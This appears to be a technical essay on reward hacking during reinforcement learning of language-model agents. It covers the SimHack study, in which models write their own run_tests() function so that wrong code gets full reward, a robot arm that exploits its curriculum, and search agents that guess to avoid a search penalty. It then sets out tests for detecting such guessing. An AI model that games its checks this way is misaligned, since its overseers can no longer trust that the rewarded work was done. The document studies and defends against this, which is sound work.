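The order of the training questions can affect reward hacking too. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this in programming tasks with a deliberate flaw. According to the prompt, a function called run_tests() will check the solution, but the prompt doesn't include the function. A model can therefore write its own version that accepts a wrong program, and receive full reward. The paper defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the attempts exploit the flaw.

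Their simulator predicts the onset of hacking without running the full training. It tracks the probabilities that the model solves each problem, hacks it or does neither. At each simulated step, it draws outcomes for the scheduled problems and updates the probabilities for all problems, because a rewarded hack on one can make hacking more likely on others. The researchers fitted these updates to ten training runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used them to predict the behaviour of a 4-billion-parameter model.

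The main test varied the learning rate, the number of attempts and the order of the problems, and the typical error in the predicted onset of hacking was 11.3 per cent. A separate test compared eight orders of the same problems. Four were standard: random, easiest first, most hackable first and most hackable last. The researchers designed many others by hand and chose four that the simulator predicted would delay hacking. The predicted and actual rankings of the eight orders had a correlation of 0.79, and hacking began 96.6 per cent later on average under the chosen orders than under the standard ones. The chosen orders also produced 4.7 per cent more honest solutions, in relative terms, before hacking began.

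Deng and colleagues confirmed the predictions with real training, which is good evidence that training order can delay hacking. The starting model mattered less than one might expect, since a model that hacked more at first did not always reach the onset sooner.

Training on easy problems first, as curricula commonly do, led to earlier hacking than many of the alternatives did. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems for the end, when the model rarely finds honest solutions that could be rewarded instead of hacks. The same could happen to a search agent that saw most of its multi-hop questions late in training, with a penalty already active. Few searches would succeed, so guessing would be relatively more rewarding. Nobody has tested this, but it is a reason to include multi-hop questions throughout training.

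Applying the simulator to search agents would be harder, because it needs a label for every hack. A program can check whether a model has rewritten its tests, but a lucky guess looks the same as a correct answer from memory, so the developer would first have to estimate how often the model knows the answer. The simulator also requires ten small runs upfront, which take about 133 GPU-hours in total, compared with about 49 for one run of the larger model. It therefore saves compute only if it replaces three or more full runs.

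### A hack in the second phase of a curriculum

A curriculum can also lead an agent to a flaw it had not exploited before. In *Achieving Goals using Reward Shaping and Curriculum Learning*, Anca, Thomas and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to stack three cubes. The curriculum began with one cube and added another whenever accuracy passed 90 per cent. In one version, each phase also gave the arm more time.

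In the second phase of that version, the arm learned to place the first cube correctly and then push it away with the second. This postponed the start of a new episode, which finishing the stack would have triggered. In the new episode, the cubes would be far from their targets and the arm would lose reward for the distance.

The loss at the start of each episode had always been part of the reward. When there was only one cube, placing it correctly finished the task, but adding a second cube meant the arm could collect a bonus for the first and keep the episode going.

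Anca and colleagues responded by raising the bonuses for reaching each goal. They had to raise them carefully, because bonuses that were too large led the arm to throw the cubes towards their targets without building a tower. Gradually increasing the time didn't help learning either. With two cubes, the arm reached 90 per cent accuracy when it had the full time from the start and 67 per cent when the time grew in phases.

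The same reasoning applies to a search penalty. In SAAS, a correct guess still gets the best efficiency score after the switch, and GRPO still magnifies small deductions when every answer is right. EAPO's penalty is weakest while the agent is struggling and strongest once it succeeds, so the agent faces the full incentive to guess only late in training. Waiting helps because the agent may by then have learned to search well enough that guessing no longer earns more reward. On questions where guessing still earns more, the schedule only postpones the problem.

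Delaying reward hacking can be enough if training ends before it takes over. Suppose hacking normally takes over at step 100, and a better training order delays this to step 197. A run of 150 steps would finish before the takeover, although some attempts might already be hacks. Hacking could still take over in a longer run, or sooner with a different model, so a developer who changes either should test the schedule again.

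## Checking that a more frugal agent still gathers evidence

An agent that searches less after training may have dropped only the unnecessary searches, or it may have started to guess. Average accuracy doesn't always distinguish the two, because some guesses are right and a drop in accuracy on hard questions can barely change the average when most questions are easy.

### The same model without the penalty

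The most informative comparison is with the same base model trained on the outcome reward alone, because published systems differ from the new agent in too many other ways. The results for SAAS illustrate this. The table gives the averages Tang and colleagues report over the seven usual benchmarks. RFT (rejection sampling fine-tuning) trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts, with and without search, and StepSearch trains it to plan its searches step by step.

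| System | Accuracy, 3B (%) | Searches, 3B | Accuracy, 7B (%) | Searches, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFT | 40.6 | 1.63 | 45.7 | 1.56 |
| Search-R1 | 41.2 | 1.47 | 42.9 | 1.25 |
| StepSearch | 38.7 | 1.69 | 47.6 | 1.69 |
| HiPRAG | 43.6 | 1.89 | 49.8 | 2.19 |
| SAAS | 45.8 | 1.13 | 48.7 | 0.97 |
| Outcome reward only | 46.5 | 2.26 | 50.2 | 2.94 |

SAAS beats Search-R1 by 4.6 points with the smaller model and 5.8 with the larger one. Tang and colleagues also trained an agent without any penalty, and it beats Search-R1 by 5.3 and 7.3 points, so the lead comes from other parts of their training and the penalty slightly reduced it. They present the comparison with published systems as their main result and put the agent trained without a penalty in an appendix, so a reader could easily conclude that the penalty improved accuracy.

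The 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 agent scores 40.0 per cent on Bamboogle in the SAAS paper and 52.0 per cent in *BAPO*, by Liu and colleagues, even though both use GPT-4 as the judge. Search-R1's average number of searches also varies with the set-up, from 1.72 to 3.00 in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026).

### What SAAS saved and what it lost

Each cell below gives the result for the outcome-only agent, followed by the result for SAAS.

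| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 69.3 → 69.2 | 73.9 → 74.0 | 74.6 → 73.6 |
| PopQA | 46.3 → 45.1 | 48.0 → 47.4 | 49.4 → 49.0 |
| Natural Questions | 46.4 → 43.6 | 48.3 → 47.8 | 49.5 → 49.6 |
| HotpotQA | 53.7 → 52.9 | 57.6 → 53.6 | 61.7 → 58.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 45.4 → 43.9 | 49.2 → 45.9 | 50.2 → 53.3 |
| MuSiQue | 21.8 → 20.9 | 25.3 → 22.6 | 29.0 → 27.3 |
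| Bamboogle | 42.4 → 44.8 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 60.8 → 58.4 |
| **Average accuracy (%)** | 46.5 → 45.8 | 50.2 → 48.7 | 53.6 → 52.8 |
| **Searches per question** | 2.26 → 1.13 | 2.94 → 0.97 | 2.21 → 1.25 |

Tang and colleagues claim that SAAS reduces over-search "while maintaining accuracy". This is nearly true on average, but not for the 7-billion-parameter agent on the three large multi-hop benchmarks. Results like those on TriviaQA, where the same agent made a quarter as many searches without losing accuracy, raise the average. Bamboogle also counts as much as HotpotQA in the average, although the agent's gain on Bamboogle is one question out of 125.

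The other two models don't follow the same pattern. Qwen3-4B gained 3.1 points on 2WikiMultiHopQA while making 38 per cent fewer searches, so multi-hop accuracy doesn't have to fall when an agent searches less. Qwen2.5-3B lost the most on Natural Questions, a single-hop benchmark. The 7-billion-parameter agent may have reduced its searches too much, since they fell by 69 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA. The HotpotQA results fit this explanation less well, because Qwen3-4B lost 3.5 points after a 47 per cent cut, while Qwen2.5-3B lost only 0.8 after a 50 per cent cut.

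Accuracy fell in 16 of the 21 comparisons, so a small real loss is more likely than none, though any single difference could be due to chance.

### When the trade is worth making

A small loss of accuracy can be worth accepting if it eliminates enough searches. Over 1,000 questions spread evenly across the benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter SAAS agent makes 1,970 fewer searches than the outcome-only agent and gives 15 fewer correct answers, or about 130 fewer searches for each correct answer lost. On HotpotQA alone, the figure is only about 50. If a search costs one cent, the developer saves $1.30 per lost answer across the benchmarks and 50 cents on HotpotQA. That might suit a service for casual look-ups but would hardly suit one that answers medical questions.

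Whether fewer searches are worth the lost accuracy also depends on the type of question. On the three single-hop benchmarks, this agent's searches fell from 2.33 to 0.77 per question, and its accuracy fell by 0.3 points. A developer whose users mostly ask for single facts has little reason to reject that trade-off.

A developer could also use the saved searches to recover some accuracy by running the SAAS agent three times and taking the most common answer. The three attempts together use about 2.9 searches, the same as one attempt by the outcome-only agent. Tang and colleagues didn't try this, and it would not help on questions where the agent makes the same wrong guess every time.

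It is better for the developer to decide how much accuracy loss to accept before seeing the results, and to set a separate limit for each type of question. With a limit of 2 points, the 7-billion-parameter agent would pass on average accuracy but fail on three individual benchmarks.

### Symptoms, causes and tests

Some problems show up in the logs without a special test. The table lists the most useful signs, the most likely cause of each, and a way to confirm that cause.

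| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and accuracy fall together | The penalty is removing searches the agent needs | Check whether the newly wrong answers are on questions where searches disappeared and which the model can't answer from memory |
| The agent answers a smaller share of questions | Answer avoidance, or attempts that run out of searches or text | Sort the unanswered attempts by how they ended, and measure accuracy on the answered ones |
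| More correct answers without search on yes-or-no questions | Guessing, which succeeds half the time | Ask each question again with the opposite wording |
| Many calls whose results go unused | Tool-call hacking | Replace the returned text and see whether the reasoning changes |
| Late collapse after a good peak | The penalty, or an unstable training algorithm | Resume from a checkpoint before the peak, with and without the penalty |

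For the second symptom, *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) provides useful categories for sorting attempts: correct answers, confident wrong answers, statements that the agent doesn't know, attempts that reached the limit on tool calls, and attempts that ended without a properly marked answer. The last three all lower the answer rate, but for different reasons. An agent that admits ignorance may have become more honest, while one that leaves out the answer marker has a formatting problem.

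Yes-or-no questions deserve separate treatment because they are easy to guess. SAAS treats a question as known if at least two of four attempts without search are correct, and random guessing would meet that threshold 11 times in 16. HotpotQA includes yes-or-no questions, but Tang and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

A rise in correct answers without search is ambiguous, because it can happen without any gain in knowledge if the agent simply searches less. For example, if an agent that used to search on all of 100 yes-or-no questions now flips a coin on each instead, its correct answers without search go from 0 to about 50. *MMSearch-R1* (2025), which trained a model to search for text and images, reports that the share of such answers rose after reinforcement learning and interprets this as better use of the model's own knowledge, but less searching could also raise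 the share.

A simple correction helps. If the agent knows a share *k* of the questions it answers without searching, and is right half the time on the rest, then

share correct = k + (1 − k) / 2, so k = 2 × share correct − 1

An agent that gets 60 per cent of these yes-or-no questions right can probably answer only 20 per cent of them reliably, because guessing would get about half of the rest right. This estimate fails if the agent tends to give one answer and that answer is correct more often in the benchmark, so it helps to ask each question with the opposite wording too. An agent that answers "yes" both when asked whether two directors come from the same country and when asked whether they come from different countries can't reliably answer either question.

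Late collapse is the hardest symptom to interpret because it also occurs without a search penalty, as Ma and colleagues saw. The security agents trained with the round bonus kept succeeding on their training scenarios, so the developer should look for the peak in performance on questions outside the training set.

### Repeated attempts without search

To distinguish knowledge from lucky guesses, the developer collects the questions that the frugal agent answered correctly without searching, turns search off, and asks each one many times with the model's usual sampling randomness. Consistently correct answers suggest that the model knows the fact, since a guess would be right only occasionally.

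*LiveSearchBench* (2025) compared memory with search on six of the usual benchmarks. It measured how often at least one of *k* attempts without search was correct, and compared this with the accuracy of a single attempt with search. As *k* grew, the attempts without search often matched or beat the single attempt with search, even on multi-hop questions. The paper concludes that these benchmarks reward memorised knowledge.

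That conclusion is too strong, because one success in many attempts is weak evidence that the model knows the answer. A model with a 10 per cent chance of being right on each attempt has an 81 per cent chance of being right at least once in 16. On a yes-or-no question, random guessing gives at least one correct answer in four attempts 94 per cent of the time.

The share of correct attempts is a better measure. If the developer counts a fact as known only when at least 14 of 16 attempts are correct, a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions passes about once in 500 questions. A model that always says "yes" still passes whenever "yes" is right, so the developer still needs to test each question with the opposite wording.

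### Questions newer than the training data

Repeated sampling estimates what a model already knows. Another approach is to ask about recent events, which the model knows little about. If the agent answers such a question without searching, it is almost certainly guessing.

*LiveSearchBench* generates such questions automatically. It compares two copies of Wikidata, a public database of facts, made a few months apart, and keeps the facts added or changed in between. It filters out unclear entries and turns the rest into questions, checking against the newer copy that each has exactly one answer. The questions have three levels of difficulty, from a single fact to several vague clues that together identify one person or thing. One set of 300 covers changes between May and August 2025, and another covers September to December 2021, which many models have probably seen in training.

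Without search, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct correctly answered 11.7 per cent of the 2021 questions and 2.8 per cent of the 2025 questions. A Search-R1 agent built on the same model scored 33.1 and 20.7 per cent. Search added 21.4 points on the older facts and 17.9 on the newer ones, but the model could answer almost none of the newer questions from memory. A frugal agent should therefore search on the 2025 questions about as often as the agent trained only on outcomes, and if it searches much less, the penalty is too strong.

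An agent that searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia can't find facts from 2025, so both agents need a newer collection or the live web. Models trained in 2026 may have already seen the 2025 facts, in which case the developer has to generate a new set. An agent could also do well on this test by learning to search whenever a question sounds recent, while still guessing about obscure older facts.

### Documents that contradict memory

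An agent can run searches and still answer from memory. Developers can detect this by changing facts in the documents it retrieves. The agent will repeat the false facts if it relies on the documents and give the true ones if it relies on memory.

Rousseau and colleagues did this with search agents by replacing the search engine with a language model that writes a new document for each query. They could set the share of documents that were false, irrelevant or from an apparently untrustworthy site. They tested 12 systems, including Search-R1, on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus, a harder set that agents can't answer from memory. The systems still answered many HotpotQA questions correctly when every document was factually wrong, so those answers must have come from memory or luck.

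For an agent under a search penalty, this would mean that the searches mostly had little effect on its answers to those questions, and that dropping them might do little harm. But answering correctly despite false documents isn't necessarily a fault, because an agent may rightly reject a document that contradicts a well-learned fact. The documents were also imperfect. When three people checked a sample of 50, their judgements of factual accuracy agreed with the intended labels only 85.5 per cent of the time.

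*Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which studies storing documents in a model's parameters, uses a more controlled version of the test. It starts with facts that the model already answers correctly, such as the location of a famous landmark, and edits a passage to contradict each one. It then counts how many answers match the edited value and how many match the original. With a search agent, the developer should also record whether it searched, because an agent that gives the original value may have searched and then ignored or rejected the edited document, or may not have searched and so never saw the edit.

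The same paper has a second design that avoids the conflict with memory. It makes two copies of a passage that differ only in the invented value given to one fact, then asks the same question about both. Only an agent that uses the passage can answer correctly for both copies.

In any design, the original and altered versions should share the same question and differ as little as possible. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests that compared real and fictional datasets with different questions, because a lower score on the fictional one may mean only that its questions were harder. Rewriting a whole passage causes a similar problem if it moves the evidence or changes the steps needed to reach the answer.

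The outcome-only agent should take the same test. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning can make a model rely more or less on evidence, depending on which behavior is rewarded, if the model tries that behavior often enough to succeed. A search penalty could therefore change how much an agent relies on the documents it retrieves, as well as how many it retrieves.

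### Agents that admit they don't know

In the tests so far, the agent is supposed to answer every question. *BAPO*, the two-stage method from January 2026 that rewards "I don't know", adds the possibility that the agent should decline.

Liu and colleagues first measured how outcome-only training affects this behaviour. They told a 7-billion-parameter model to say "I don't know" if it couldn't solve a question, and compared it with ReSearch, an agent trained from the same model with a reward for correctness. Training raised accuracy from 41.25 to 51.25 per cent, but cut the share of "I don't know" responses from 18.75 to 3.65 per cent. The percentages suggest that these figures come from their set of 80 validation questions, in which case refusals fell from 15 to 3. ReSearch is therefore a poor standard for judging another agent's honesty, although it is a good one for accuracy.

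Because the agent can decline to answer, Liu and colleagues report precision, the share of the answers it gives that are correct. The table averages their results for the 7-billion-parameter model over four multi-hop benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Reliability (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 51.7 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| BAPO | 50.5 | 57.8 | 56.7 |

The BAPO agent declined about 14 per cent of the questions. It lost 1.1 points of accuracy, but its precision, the share of its answers that were right, went up. Precision can be misleading by itself. Another agent in the comparison, fine-tuned on selected attempts that included refusals, had the highest precision on HotpotQA, 68.0 per cent, but it answered only about a third of the questions.

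Reliability is meant to guard against this by combining the two measures:

reliability = (1 − d) × precision + d × accuracy

where *d* is the share of questions the agent declines. Since (1 − d) × precision is the same as accuracy, the formula reduces to accuracy × (1 + d). Declining a question raises this score if the agent's chance of answering it correctly is below accuracy / (1 + d). For an agent that is right on 50 per cent of questions and declines 14 per cent, the threshold is about 44 per cent. A developer who considers a wrong answer much worse than no answer would want the agent to decline more readily than that.

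The refusals also seem well chosen. When the BAPO agent declined a question, the outcome-only agent failed all five attempts at it about 77 per cent of the time. If the refusals were random, that figure would be at most about 48 per cent, the outcome-only agent's ordinary failure rate. But the model could have answered the other 23 per cent with different training.

*BAPO* rewards an agent for declining to answer but has no search penalty. Adding one could create a new shortcut, because an agent that says "I don't know" without searching would avoid the whole penalty and could still earn the reward for declining. The agent could also decline too early, since Xie and colleagues found that models decline unanswerable questions more reliably when the search results contain negative evidence, which an agent that never searches won't see. A developer who combines the reward and the penalty should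 therefore count the searches before each refusal and check how many of the refused questions the outcome-only agent answers after searching.
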